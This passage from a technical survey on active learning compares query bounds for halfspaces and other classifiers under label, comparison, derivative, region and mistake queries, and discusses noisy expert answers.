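The sample has to be larger when more hyperplanes define a cell. Earlier versions used simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, which depend on up to d(d + 3)/2 hyperplanes. Ezra and Sharir use prisms that depend on at most 2d, which in ten dimensions is 20 instead of 65.

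To build the prism, the learner finds the sampled hyperplanes directly above and below the hidden point, then repeats the search in one dimension fewer, and so on. This takes about d log d questions for each of d dimensions, so about log n rounds take on the order of d² log d · log n questions in total. *Decomposing arrangements of hyperplanes* (2017) uses prisms to speed up queries in a point-location data structure by about a factor of d. It also rigorously analyzes how Meiser's method trades storage for speed, replacing the original analysis, which it criticizes as sketchy.

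### Comparisons with weights

Ezra and Sharir's questions can combine many pool points, but Kane, Lovett and Moran (2018), in *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems*, allow only two at a time. In a generalized comparison, the learner chooses points x and y and weights α and β, and asks whether αf(x) − βf(y) is at least 0. Equal positive weights give a plain comparison, and β = 0 gives a label query. If both scores and both weights are positive, the question is whether f(x) is at least β/α times f(y).

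The three-dimensional counterexample, in which point j was 10^j (1, j, j²), no longer works when the learner can use weights in its comparisons. The learner knew that points 1 and 3 were negative and that point 1 scored higher, which was consistent with both g_0 and g_2. It can now also ask whether f(x_3) is at least 100·f(x_1). Under g_0, f(x_3) is −17,000 and 100·f(x_1) is −1,000, so the answer is no. Under g_2, both are −1,000, so the answer is yes. The learner can therefore distinguish the two functions without asking about point 2, the only point where their labels differ.

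In this example, the useful weights undo the factors 10^j. For other pools, Kane and colleagues find them with a theorem that Forster published in 2002. It applies to points in general position, here meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. The theorem provides an invertible linear map T such that the rescaled points x′ = Tx/|Tx| are in isotropic position, meaning that the average of (v·x′)² is 1/d for every vector v of length 1. In this sense, the points are spread evenly over all directions.

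The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie in almost the same direction. Dividing their first coordinates by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we then scale these to length 1, the squares of their scores add up to 1 for every w of length 1, so at least one score has an absolute value of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we instead scale the original points to length 1, w = (0, 1) gives both a score of only about 0.1 in absolute value.

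The map doesn't change any labels, because a matching change to w keeps every product w·x the same. Comparing the rescaled points means asking whether f(x)/|Tx| is at least f(y)/|Ty|, which is a generalized comparison. The learner can compute the weights from the coordinates without making any queries.

Isotropic position also guarantees that some scores are large. If w has length 1 in the new coordinates, at least a fraction 1/(2d) of the points have scores above √(1/(2d)) in absolute value. Otherwise the average squared score would be below 1/(2d) + 1/(2d) = 1/d. In ten dimensions, at least one point in 20 has a score above 0.22 in absolute value. For these points, the learner can use the earlier argument about small negative coefficients. That argument required knowing a minimal ratio for the hidden function, but here the learner can check the necessary condition from its sample's coordinates.

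In each round, the learner draws about d² log d points, asks for their labels and sorts their rescaled scores. On average, it can then infer at least 1/(40d) of the remaining labels. About d log n rounds are enough, so the expected total number of queries is on the order of d³ log d · log n. Removing the randomness multiplies this by another factor of d.

If the points are not in general position, Kane and colleagues move them by smaller and smaller amounts and take a limit of the resulting trees. This extends the bound of d⁴ log d · log n to every finite set. In 2017 they conjectured a smaller bound, with only about d log n such questions needed.

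### About d log n questions

If the learner may ask about any invented point, it can come much closer to the counting bound of d log n. Hopkins and colleagues measure other scores against that of a reference point r, whose score f(r) is positive. For a direction u, the label of u − αr shows whether f(u) is at least αf(r), so the learner can estimate the ratio f(u)/f(r) as closely as it likes by binary search over α.

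Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, r = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The learner finds that f(u)/f(r) is 1/3, to within 0.01. For the pool point (2, −5), it estimates f(x)/f(r) as 2 − 5/3 = 1/3, with an error of at most 0.05, so the point must be positive. The point (100, −299) also has a ratio of 1/3, but the error could be almost 3. The method therefore works only for points whose scores are large compared with the error.

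Isotropic position again ensures there are enough such points. But measuring all d directions takes at least about d questions, and the guarantee covers only about 1/d of the points, so labelling most of the pool this way would take about d² questions, times a logarithmic factor. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this by measuring fewer directions when fewer points have large scores.

They prove that the scores of points in approximately isotropic position always have a gap. For some j between 1 and d, at least a fraction j/d of the points score above some level t, and all but a fraction 5j/d score far below it. The points with tiny scores nearly fill a subspace of dimension d minus a multiple of j, and this subspace contributes almost nothing to the large scores. The learner ignores it and measures only the remaining directions, whose number is proportional to j. This takes about j log² d questions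 and labels a fraction j/d of the points. The number of questions per labeled point is therefore about the same for every j, and about d log² d questions label almost the whole pool.

Some pools can't be brought into isotropic position. In three dimensions, for example, no map works if more than a third of the points lie on one line through the origin, or more than two thirds on one plane through it. Hopkins and colleagues show that a pool can be brought into approximately isotropic position unless its points are crowded into a subspace in this way. If they are, the learner works inside a crowded subspace, where a suitable map exists.

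The learner finds the low-scoring subspace from a random sample, so it may be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues run the procedure about log(n/δ) times, giving more weight each time to points that earlier runs left unlabelled, and take a majority vote on each point. With probability at least 1 − δ, this labels every point correctly, using on the order of d log² d · log(n/δ) questions. They also give a version that checks its assumptions and never makes a mistake. It needs d log² d · log n questions in expectation, plus a term that doesn't depend on n and grows slightly faster than d.

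The table compares these bounds for a million points in ten dimensions. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the last column shows how the methods rank but not how many questions each would need.

| Method | Questions | Formula | Value for d = 10, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiser | Invented points | d⁵ log n | 2 million |
| Ezra and Sharir | Invented points | d² log d · log n | 6,600 |
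| Kane and colleagues | Weighted comparisons | d⁴ log d · log n | 660,000 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, δ = 1% | Invented points | d log² d · log(n/δ) | 2,900 |
| Counting bound | Any yes/no questions | d log n | 199 |

The same method, combined with a passive learner in the usual way, learns halfspaces on any distribution with about d log² d · log(d/(εδ)) questions. Earlier heuristic methods had seemed to need only about d log(1/ε) questions in experiments, but nobody had proved a bound close to that.

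### Do any three numbers add up to zero?

For some pools, plain comparisons already do almost as well. The k-SUM problem, which generalizes 3-SUM, is to decide whether any k of d given numbers add up to 0. Here k is the number of terms, not the inference dimension. As before, w is the list of numbers, and each label is the sign of one of the sums. The answer is yes if any label is zero. A comparison shows which of two sums is larger.

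Because every coordinate is 0 or 1, the same differences between points recur. Suppose a learner compares p + q + s with p + q + r and finds that the first is at least as large, so s ≥ r. If it also knows that t + u + r is positive, it can infer that t + u + s is positive without asking about that sum. With 100 numbers, 4,753 sums of three contain r but not s, and this one comparison shows that replacing r with s doesn't lower any of them. The bad set in three dimensions has no such repetition because its coordinates grow too quickly.

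An earlier bound from Kane and colleagues for points with few nonzero coordinates implies that the inference dimension is at most on the order of d log k. For fixed k, each round then takes about d log d questions. The pool has at most d^k points, so about k log d rounds are enough, and the total is on the order of kd log² d questions.

A comparison of two sums involves up to six of the numbers, and slightly simpler questions would not be enough. Jeff Erickson's 1995 lower bound of order d² for 3-SUM with labels alone covers all questions that involve at most three of the numbers. Nir Ailon and Bernard Chazelle later showed that with five numbers or fewer, the number of questions needed still grows at least as fast as d raised to some fixed power greater than 1.

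Given two lists of m numbers each, the same method sorts all m² sums of a number from one list and a number from the other. Michael Fredman showed in 1976 that comparing the sums directly takes on the order of m² questions. If the learner can also ask which of two differences between sums is larger, on the order of m log² m questions are enough.

These bounds don't give running times. Ezra and Sharir count each question in a linear decision tree as one unit and ignore all other work. They also allow a different tree for every d and don't count the work of constructing it. With 1,000 numbers there are about 166 million sums of three, so a learner that checks whether it can infer the answer for each one does far more work than the number of questions would indicate.

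*Solving k-SUM using few linear queries* (Cardinal, Iacono and Ooms, 2015) presents an algorithm that asks on the order of d³ log³ d questions but runs in about d^(⌈k/2⌉+8) time, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. For 3-SUM, the running time is about d¹⁰, while a simple hashing method takes about d². Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie used decision trees to solve 3-SUM in less than quadratic time, but they saved only logarithmic factors.

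When a specialist has to answer each question and computing power is plentiful, the number of questions is the more useful measure. In that case, it also matters whether the specialist can answer the questions.

### What the expert has to answer

Labels and plain comparisons depend only on which scores are positive and how the scores are ordered. Cubing every score therefore leaves their answers the same, but it can change the answers to weighted comparisons. Suppose f(x) = 2 and f(y) = 3, and the learner asks whether 2f(x) is at least f(y). The answer is yes, because 4 is more than 3. After cubing, the scores are 8 and 27, and the answer is no, because 16 is less than 27.

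An expert therefore has to judge the ratio of two scores, on the scale where the score is a linear function of the features. In the film example, the learner might ask whether someone liked one film at least 100 times as much as another. Few people could answer this meaningfully, even though both films exist.

Kane and colleagues note that people often rate examples from 1 to 10, and that comparing such ratings is like making a coarse generalized comparison. These ratings may help when the useful weights are similar in size, but they wouldn't resolve the three-dimensional counterexample, where the weights for points 1 and 3 already differ by a factor of 100.

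Weighted comparisons keep some of the pool's structure. If each point has at most three nonzero coordinates, a question about two points involves at most six coordinates. Ezra and Sharir's method loses this property because it has to rotate the coordinates, after which a question may involve all of them.

Another difficulty is that a pool of n points allows only finitely many labels and plain comparisons but infinitely many weighted comparisons. Kane and colleagues leave open whether a finite list of rules for combining pool points would be enough in three or more dimensions.

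The near-optimal learner uses a random combination of pool points as its reference point and subtracts multiples of it from directions it has computed. The result may not correspond to any film, patient or peptide, and the expert may have no sensible label for it. In their paper on the power of comparisons, Hopkins and colleagues caution that arbitrary linear questions may be too powerful a model in practice.

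### With and without invented points

The alternative is to ask only about real points and restrict the boundary to D known directions. Black and colleagues need on the order of D + log n labels for this. Sorting the points along each direction and running a separate binary search in each order takes about D log n labels. Their method needs fewer because each label gives information about all D orders at once.

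For each direction, their learner keeps an interval that must contain the change from negative to positive if that direction is the right one. It predicts that points below the interval are negative and points above it are positive. If a point lies below the interval in one direction's order and above the interval in another's, its label rules out one of the two directions. If there are no such conflicts or similar ones, some point separates the predicted negatives from the predicted positives in every order. The learner asks for the labels of this point and a neighbour, and can then either finish with one direction or set aside at least a third of the remaining points.

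With 100 directions and a million points, the algorithm needs at most about 1,200 labels, while separate binary searches would take about 2,100.

If the learner may mislabel a share ε of the points, the bound becomes the smaller of D + log(1/ε) and (log D)/ε, up to a constant. At an error of 1%, the two are equal at about 1,000 directions. With more directions, the second is smaller, and it grows in proportion to 1/ε, as in passive learning. Black and colleagues also allow an adversary to corrupt a small share of the labels, up to a constant times ε, and this raises the bound by at most a factor of log D.

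When the direction is unrestricted, invented points reduce the number of questions for the circle in Dasgupta's example from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). The learner can draw a square around the circle and search the square's corners and edges as before.

Letting the learner invent points to ask about doesn't help with every class. In an example from Wang and Dughmi, each classifier is positive on one interval between 0 and 1 and negative elsewhere, and the interval can be arbitrarily short. A negative answer at any point, invented or from the pool, reveals almost nothing about where a short interval might be, so the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε questions.

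A learner that asks only about points on the circle has the same difficulty with halfspaces. But with halfspaces it can also ask about points off the circle, such as the corners of the square, where a single label gives information about many pool points.

A learner that can make up its own questions still needs unlabelled samples. Wang and Dughmi note that without them, all the data could lie in regions the learner never asked about.

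Intervals and halfspaces in the plane both have an infinite star number, so the star number can't predict when invented points help. Wang and Dughmi show that a natural extension of a related measure, the teaching dimension, can't predict this either. They propose the "synthesized halving dimension", based on the halving of candidates that allows fast learning from a pool. They conjecture that an infinite class can be learned with on the order of log(1/ε) invented questions exactly when this dimension is bounded by a constant.

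## Which extra questions help with other kinds of classifier?

A learner that can ask only for labels cannot efficiently find a short positive interval on a line, even if it can make up the points it asks about. The interval from a to b is the set where the quadratic f(x) = −(x − a)(x − b) is at least 0. It rises to the left of the interval's midpoint and falls to the right. If the expert can say whether f is rising at a given point, the learner can approach the midpoint by binary search, then search for one endpoint on each side.

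In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) work out which extra questions help with polynomial threshold functions of any degree. Such a function labels a number x by the sign of a polynomial f of degree at most d. In a derivative query, the learner picks a pool point x and asks whether the i-th derivative of f is at least 0 there. If f describes a patient's health over time, the sign of the first derivative shows whether the patient is recovering or getting sicker.

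### A cubic on the line

Let the pool be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and let the hidden function be f(x) = (x − 100)(x − 300)(x − 800). The learner knows only that the degree is at most 3. It starts with the second derivative and works down:

1. The second derivative is 6x − 2,400, a straight line, so its sign changes at most once. Binary search finds the change between 399 and 400 with at most 12 questions.
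2. The first derivative only falls up to 399 and only rises from 400 on, so its sign changes at most once in each part. Two more searches find changes between 191 and 192 and between 608 and 609, with at most 23 questions.
3. The pool now has four stretches: 1–191, 192–399, 400–608 and 609–1,000. Within each one, f only rises or only falls, so its label changes at most once. Label queries find changes after 99, 300 and 799. Both ends of the third stretch are negative, so everything between them is too. This step takes at most 33 questions.

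The total is at most 68 questions for 1,000 points. A cubic needs at most seven searches, so the bound for a million points is 7 × 22 = 154 questions.

For degree d, the derivatives together have on the order of d² roots, which limits each level to about d² stretches. With d levels, the learner uses on the order of d³ log n questions, while counting the labelings gives a lower bound of about d log n.

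The inference dimension is also finite. If f and all its derivatives have the same signs at three points, f only rises or only falls between the outer two, so the middle point's label can be inferred from them. Any d² + d + 3 points include three such points, so 15 points are enough for a cubic.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use this to reduce how often the learner has to wait for answers. The learner chooses a number α and sends its questions in large random batches. This takes at most 1 + 2/α rounds on average and on the order of d³n^α/α questions, where n is the pool size. With α = 1/2, it takes at most five rounds on average, but the number of questions grows like the square root of n.

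The learner needs every derivative from the first to the (d − 1)th. If one is missing, it may have to ask about a number of points proportional to n. For example, x³ and x³ − 648x² + 7,776x are both positive and rising at the points 6 and 9,938,374, and their third derivatives are the same everywhere. At 215, x³ is positive and the other function is negative. A single question about the second derivative at 6 would distinguish them, but without it the learner has to ask about 215. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues extend this example to any number of points.

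Derivatives also stop helping when the polynomial has two variables. Even for degree 2, a learner that can ask for the signs of all first and second derivatives may still need a number of questions proportional to n.

These are worst cases, in which two roots can be so close together that random points miss the gap. If the pool points and the d real roots are uniformly random between 0 and 1, labels alone are enough. The learner queries the labels of random points until it has seen d changes of sign, then locates each change by binary search. On average this takes on the order of d² log d · log n labels.

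### Boxes, trees and a small memory

An axis-aligned box sets a range for each of d features, and a point is positive if every feature is in range. With labels alone, no finite number of queries is enough for a reliable learner. In their paper on bounded memory, Hopkins and colleagues add an "odd-one-out" query, in which the expert names one out-of-range feature of a negative point and says whether it is too high or too low. For example, if a diner says that a dish is too salty, every saltier dish is also negative, whatever its other features are.

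The learner can discard most of the answers. For each of the 2d possible complaints, it keeps the mildest example, such as the least salty dish that was still too salty. It also keeps the positive points with the highest and lowest value of each feature, again at most 2d points. Together these determine every label that the full set of answers determined. The learner needs on the order of d log(1/(εδ)) questions.

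Hopkins and colleagues call this property lossless sample compression. A class has a lossless compression scheme of size k if every set of points with the same label has a subset of at most k points whose answers imply every label that the answers about the whole set imply. Half-planes with comparisons have a scheme of size 5, which keeps the five points that describe the widest cone.

A finite inference dimension doesn't obviously guarantee lossless compression. It ensures that, among any k points, the label of at least one follows from the answers about the others. Suppose the label of x follows from a comparison between y and z, and the label of y follows from other answers. The learner can discard x, but if it then discards y, it loses the comparison it needed to infer the label of x. Lossless compression prevents this and also preserves inferences about points outside the sample.

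With a scheme of size k, the learner works as it did for half-planes. It collects 6k undecided points with the same label, then compresses them and the k points in memory to k points, so it never stores more than 7k points of either label, however small ε is. Kane and colleagues had asked whether a combinatorial measure could determine which classes a learner can handle in bounded memory. Lossless compression is sufficient, but Hopkins and colleagues don't show that it is necessary.

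The third example is the decision tree, which sorts points into leaves by testing one feature at a time and gives each leaf a label. The extra question is whether two points are in the same leaf, like asking someone whether two films they like belong to the same genre. Each leaf is a box, so for a tree with s leaves the learner keeps at most 2d points per leaf, or 2ds in all. It needs on the order of ds² log(1/(εδ)) questions. If s is unknown, the learner can start with a small guess and double it whenever too many new points remain undecided.

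These questions help because two leaves can have the same label. A short positive interval on a line is a tree with three leaves, two of them negative, so a learner can't tell from two negative labels whether the points are on the same side of the interval. If every box had its own label, the learner could tell. For that case, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, show that it is enough to keep asking for the label of a random undecided point. With n points and k boxes in d dimensions, this takes on the order of kd log(n/(kd)) labels. For a million points and ten boxes in ten dimensions, their bound is at most about 5,300 labels, with no extra questions.

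### Asking about a whole region

With a region query, the learner asks whether all the points in some region have a given label. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* shows how this works for half-planes. Two lines can always divide a pool in the plane into four parts with about a quarter of the points each. The boundary crosses each of these lines at most once, so it enters at most three of the four parts, and all the points in the remaining part have the same label. The learner finds that part by asking, for each of the four, whether all its points are positive and whether all are negative. Eight questions are therefore enough to label about a quarter of the pool. The learner then repeats the process on the unlabeled points, and about 400 questions are enough for a pool of a million.

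The lower bound from the inference dimension has little force here, because a single question can involve a quarter of the pool.

The same approach works for any class of VC dimension d, with on the order of d log n questions. The learner lists the labelings that are still possible, then goes through the pool in a fixed order. At each point, it keeps only the labelings that agree with the majority of those left. Each step keeps at least half of them, so at some stage the remaining group has between a third and two thirds of the original list. The learner then asks whether the true labeling agrees with this group on all the points so far. That takes two region queries, one for the points the group labels positive and one for those it labels negative. Either outcome rules out at least a third of the list.

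To keep the questions simple, the learner must fix the family of permitted regions before it sees the pool. The paper measures the family's complexity by its VC dimension, which limits how many bits it takes to describe a region to the expert. For a class of VC dimension d, a family of VC dimension 6d is always enough. For some of these classes, the number of questions must grow like a power of n if the family's VC dimension is (d − 2)/3 or less.

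The reason is that simple regions can't isolate some sets of points. Suppose the points in some set C are all positive except perhaps one, and everything outside C is negative. A region with two or more points from C and at least one from outside contains both labels whether or not C has a negative point, so the answer is always no and the learner learns nothing. Useful regions must lie inside C or contain only one of its points. If the family of regions is too simple, some large C has only small regions inside it, and covering C takes many questions.

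For classes with more structure, the learner can ask about much simpler regions. For a union of d intervals on a line, the learner can ask about one interval at a time and use binary search to find how far the current label extends. For a box in d dimensions, it can ask whether all the points above some value of one feature are negative. Both methods take on the order of d log n questions.

These two methods also work if the expert answers about a larger set of points than the pool. A language model acting as the expert, for example, wouldn't know which points are in the learner's pool, so its "no" may be due to a point the learner has never seen.

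The paper's halfspace learner can also handle this. It keeps a guess at the boundary and asks whether all the points well inside the guessed positive side are positive. If they are, it has labelled many points at once. Otherwise, it repeatedly divides the region until it finds a tiny box containing a mistake, and it can use any point in that box to correct the guess. This takes on the order of d³ log n questions, up to logarithmic factors in d, but the regions are more complicated than in the general method.

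### Asking the expert to point something out

The expert can point to an example instead of answering yes or no. In a class-conditional query, the learner presents a set of points and a label, and the expert picks out a point with that label or says there is none. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) gives the example of asking the expert to point to a house among about a hundred thumbnail images on a screen. Finding one house is much faster than labelling every image.

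A mistake query is similar, except that the learner presents its own predictions and the expert points to one that is wrong. When there are only two labels, two class-conditional queries can replace a mistake query. The learner asks for a negative among the points it predicted to be positive, and for a positive among those it predicted to be negative.

Mistake queries make it easy to halve the number of possible labelings. The learner predicts each point's label by a majority vote of the labelings still possible, so any mistake the expert finds rules out at least half of them. A million points in the plane have about 10¹² possible labelings, so after at most 39 corrections only one remains, and the learner needs at most 40 queries in all.

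Most of this advantage disappears when labels are noisy. Suppose even the best classifier in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, and the learner wants an error of at most η + ε. For a fixed number of possible labels and η below 1/32, Balcan and Hanneke show that a learner using class-conditional queries needs about dη²/ε² queries, while a passive learner needs about dη/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. With η = 2% and ε = 0.5%, that is 16d queries instead of 800d labels. But both numbers grow like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so the number of queries no longer grows only logarithmically.

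Their algorithm uses a robust form of halving to find a rough classifier with an error of at most about 10η. It then takes a sample as large as a passive learner would need and queries for the rough classifier's mistakes until there are none left. This step saves queries because it uses them only to find the mistakes, which make up about 10η of the sample.

No learner can do much better, because in some data sets the labels of the points that matter are almost coin flips. A learner can find a positive example among those points by asking for the labels of about two random ones, so having the expert point one out saves very few queries.

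Rarer errors also limit the benefit. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each point's label is wrong with probability α, independently of the others. A learner that asks for the labels of random points then finds the label it wants after at most about 1/α tries on average. Balcan and Hanneke use this to show that class-conditional queries improve on ordinary active learning by at most a factor of about 2/α, which is about 20 with 10% noise. For intervals on a line, a learner again needs at least on the order of α/ε class-conditional queries.

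### Many possible labels, one question each

With more than two labels, one yes/no question may not reveal a point's label. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study a learner that receives random examples and may ask, once per example, whether the true label is in a set the learner picks from a fixed list. For example, a patient's infection may have been caused by any one of eight species of bacteria, and each drug works against a known subset of them. Trying a drug shows whether the species is in that drug's subset.

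Their query dimension D starts with the cost of telling apart a set C of candidate labels. A strategy of at most t questions divides C into groups that the answers can't separate any further. If there are m groups, with m at least 2, the strategy's cost is

t · (|C| − 1) / (m − 1),

and the cost of C is the lowest that any strategy achieves. For the eight species, three questions about arbitrary subsets are enough to identify the right one, and the cost is 3. If each drug works against only one species, t questions make at most t + 1 groups, so the cost is 7.

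To extend this to a class of classifiers, choose some examples and a set of ways in which the class can label them. For each example, fix the labels of all the others and find the cost of the candidates that remain, taking the lowest cost over all the ways of fixing those labels. Then add up these lowest costs. D is the largest total over all choices of examples and sets of labelings. If there are 100 kinds of patient and the species for one kind gives no information about the species for the others, D is 300 with arbitrary subsets and 700 with single-species drugs.

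Hutton and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of D/ε examples and at most about D²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If the permitted questions can always split the candidates into two groups of similar size, about D/ε examples are enough.

The query dimension therefore determines the factor in front of 1/ε, but whether a learner can replace 1/ε with log(1/ε) depends on the inference dimension. The learner here can't choose its examples, so it has to wait for rare ones to appear. None of its questions relate one example to another. With only two labels, every useful question is a label query and D equals the VC dimension. For half-planes, D is 3. Their inference dimension is infinite with labels alone and 5 with comparisons.

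### Fewer questions, but harder ones

Halving always works when any question is allowed, so a small number of questions means little unless an expert can answer each one. The table compares four methods on a pool of a million points. The number for comparison queries is an average, and the others are upper limits or close to them.

| Questions | Classifier | Number of questions | Points in one question |
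|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and derivatives | Cubic on a line | 154 | 1 |
| Labels and comparisons | Half-plane | 600 | 1 or 2 |
| Regions | Half-plane | 400 | Up to about 250,000 |
| Mistakes | Half-plane | 40 | Up to 1 million |

Mistake queries need the fewest questions by far, but the expert has to check a prediction for every point in the pool. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* objects that the learner would essentially have to send its whole data set with each question. Its region queries avoid this, since two lines and a label are enough to describe a region in the plane. But these questions can still be hard to answer. An expert who can judge only one point at a time might have to look at all 250,000 before saying yes, and at that rate it would be less work to ask for the labels.

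Derivative queries involve only one point, but they become harder to answer as the degree rises. A doctor can often say whether a patient is recovering, which is a question about the first derivative. A cubic also requires the second derivative, which here means whether the rate of recovery is increasing, and a quartic requires the third as well. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues consider first and second derivatives reasonable questions for a human expert and suggest leaving higher ones to physical sensors, such as those that track a moving object. A single missing derivative can raise the number of queries back to the order of n, so a learner that relies on human answers could use this method only up to about degree 3.

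## What happens when some comparisons are answered wrongly?

The savings described so far depend on correct answers. A learner that infers labels treats each answer as certain and derives many labels from it, so one mistake by the expert can make it mislabel a large part of the pool.

### One wrong answer

Take the earlier half-plane example, with f(x, y) = x + y − 1 and the positive points q = (1, 1), p = (3, 0) and r = (0, 4), which score 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the expert gets one comparison wrong and ranks p below q. The learner then puts the tip of its cone at p. Every point in this cone has the form p + α(q − p) + β(r − p), with α and β at least 0, and its true score is

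2 − α + β.

The learner labels the whole cone positive, but every point with α > 2 + β is negative. One of them is (−3, 3), where α = 3, β = 0 and the true score is −1. The cone is unbounded, so it may contain many such points. The learner can't detect the error from the answers, because the function y + 1 fits them all. The half-plane algorithm of Kane and colleagues also never queries a point once it has inferred its label.

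A wrong label can do just as much damage. If the expert calls a negative point positive, correct comparisons will rank that point below every true positive. The learner takes the lowest-scoring point labelled positive as the tip, so it chooses the mislabelled one.

Errors are also hard to avoid when there are many questions. Sorting 20 points takes about 86 comparisons. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 86 are right is 0.9^86, or about 0.0001. Even at a 1% error rate, it is 42%. The general algorithm needs about 4,200 questions for a million points in the plane, so the error rate would have to be about 1 in 40,000 for a 90% chance that every answer is right. Some wrong answers do no harm, but the learner can't tell which ones.

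### Asking the same question again

If the expert's errors are independent each time a question is asked, the learner can repeat every question and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, a majority of nine answers is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. This raises the chance of sorting the 20 points correctly from 0.01% to about 93%. With 17 answers per question, the majority answers to all 4,200 questions are right with probability 95%. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the total number of answers still grows slowly with the size of the pool.

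Repeating a question helps when the answers come from a measuring device with random fluctuations or a crowd of people whose mistakes are unrelated, but not when an expert gives the same wrong answer every time. Hopkins and colleagues assume this kind of expert in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*. If all the data sat on a single point, no learner could do better than repeat the expert's one answer. They therefore assume that the data have a continuous distribution, so that the learner can check an answer by asking about other points nearby.

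### How errors depend on the question

The simplest assumption is bounded noise, also called Massart noise, which means that every answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, for some fixed λ above 0. An error rate of 10% means λ = 0.4.

In practice, people may find it harder to compare items with similar scores. Let Δ be the difference between the two scores. Under Tsybakov noise, the chance of a right answer exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks like |Δ|^(κ−1) as Δ approaches 0. For label queries, the score replaces Δ. Setting κ = 1 gives bounded noise, and a larger κ makes answers to close comparisons more random.

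The Bradley–Terry model gives an exact formula. The expert ranks x above y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = f(x) − f(y).

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a broader model, in which the expert adds a random error to each score before comparing them. Another special case, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian one. When the score difference Δ is small, the Bradley–Terry probability is about 1/2 + Δ/4, so it behaves like Tsybakov noise with κ = 2. The last column below assumes that the expert's errors are independent.

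| Difference in score | Chance of a right answer | Answers needed for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | about 20 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 216,000 |

This is a problem for active learning because close comparisons are often the most informative, and some methods, such as the two-step learner for log-concave data, rely on them. *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018) notes that many active learners query the points where noise is worst, and recommends showing people films that differ enough to make the choice easy.

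Adversarial noise limits only the share ν′ of random pairs that the expert gets wrong, with no assumption about which pairs are hard. The answers may even contradict each other, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Sorting into groups

One way to live with wrong comparisons is to ask less of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use comparisons only to put the points in rough order, and leave it to the labels to locate the boundary. Their definition of ν′ counts a mistake only if the two points have opposite labels. For a sample of n points, the procedure is as follows:

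1. Sort the points with Quicksort, using the expert's comparisons.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of εn/2 points.
3. Run a binary search over the groups. At each step, ask for the labels of a few random points in one group and take the majority.
4. Label every group above the boundary group positive and every group below it negative. Give the boundary group its own majority label.

With ε = 1% there are 200 groups, and the search visits about eight of them. The number of labels per group grows only like log(log(1/ε)/δ), so the total number of labels doesn't depend on the dimension or the sample size. The fraction of wrong labels can be as high as a small constant times ε.

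The method works because a few wrong comparisons can't leave many groups badly mixed. If two groups each contained many positives and many negatives, the positives in the lower group would all rank below the negatives in the upper one, producing many misordered pairs. On average, Quicksort leaves no more misordered pairs of opposite labels than the expert's own answers contain. If the expert misorders few such pairs, at most one group can be badly mixed, and the search finds it or stops right next to it.

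Sorting is the expensive part, at well over 100,000 comparisons for a sample of 10,000 points. To reduce this cost, Xu and colleagues build the procedure into existing active learners, which keep a set of candidate classifiers and sort only the points on which the candidates disagree. The number of labels is then about

log(1/ε) · log(min(1/ε, θ)) · log(1/δ),

and the number of comparisons is about θd · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ), leaving out some smaller logarithmic factors. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient. To find it, take all the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the data, and measure the share of the data on which any of them disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that second share to r.

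For halfspaces through the origin on log-concave data, Xu and colleagues give a version whose bounds don't depend on θ. It needs about d log(1/ε) comparisons, up to powers of log d, and its number of labels doesn't depend on d. The comparison bound is worse on Dasgupta's circle. When every point is positive, a classifier that makes only a tiny arc negative is almost perfect, and such arcs together cover the whole circle, so θ is about 1/ε at the scale of the target error. The learner still needs few labels, but its bound on comparisons is above d/ε, which is more than the number of labels a passive learner needs. The method helps there only if comparisons are much easier to get than labels.

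### How many wrong comparisons are too many?

Xu and colleagues' learner tolerates wrong comparisons only if their share is at most on the order of ε²δ. They prove that the ε² factor is unavoidable for any method that uses labels only to choose a cut in the sorted list.

For example, suppose the expert's ranking swaps the 1% of points just above the boundary with the 1% just below it. A random pair contains one point from each block with probability 2 × 0.01², so the expert misranks only 2 pairs in 10,000. But wherever the learner cuts the ranking, it mislabels at least 1% of the points.

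An expert who makes random errors 10% of the time is far outside this limit. If the classes are balanced, half of all pairs have opposite labels, so ν′ is 5%. For ε = 1%, the limit is at most 0.01%.

Xu and colleagues suggest a way around this when the errors are random. The learner first learns a rule that predicts which of two points scores higher, treating this as a separate classification problem. It then sorts the points with that rule instead of asking the expert. With bounded noise, the number of comparisons needed to learn the rule grows only logarithmically as ν′ shrinks. With κ = 2, as in the Bradley–Terry model, it grows like (1/ν′)². Since ν′ has to be about ε², that is 1/ε⁴, or 100 million comparisons at an error of 1%, before counting other factors.

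### Checking a point against its neighbours

The rough order is no use to a learner that wants to infer labels by linear programming, because there a single wrong comparison can do the damage described at the start. Hopkins and colleagues therefore extract a small set of answers that are almost certainly right, and give only those to the linear program. For bounded noise, each round goes like this:

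1. Draw a sample and ask for labels and comparisons. Treat the boundary as one more item in the list, whose comparison with x is the label of x.
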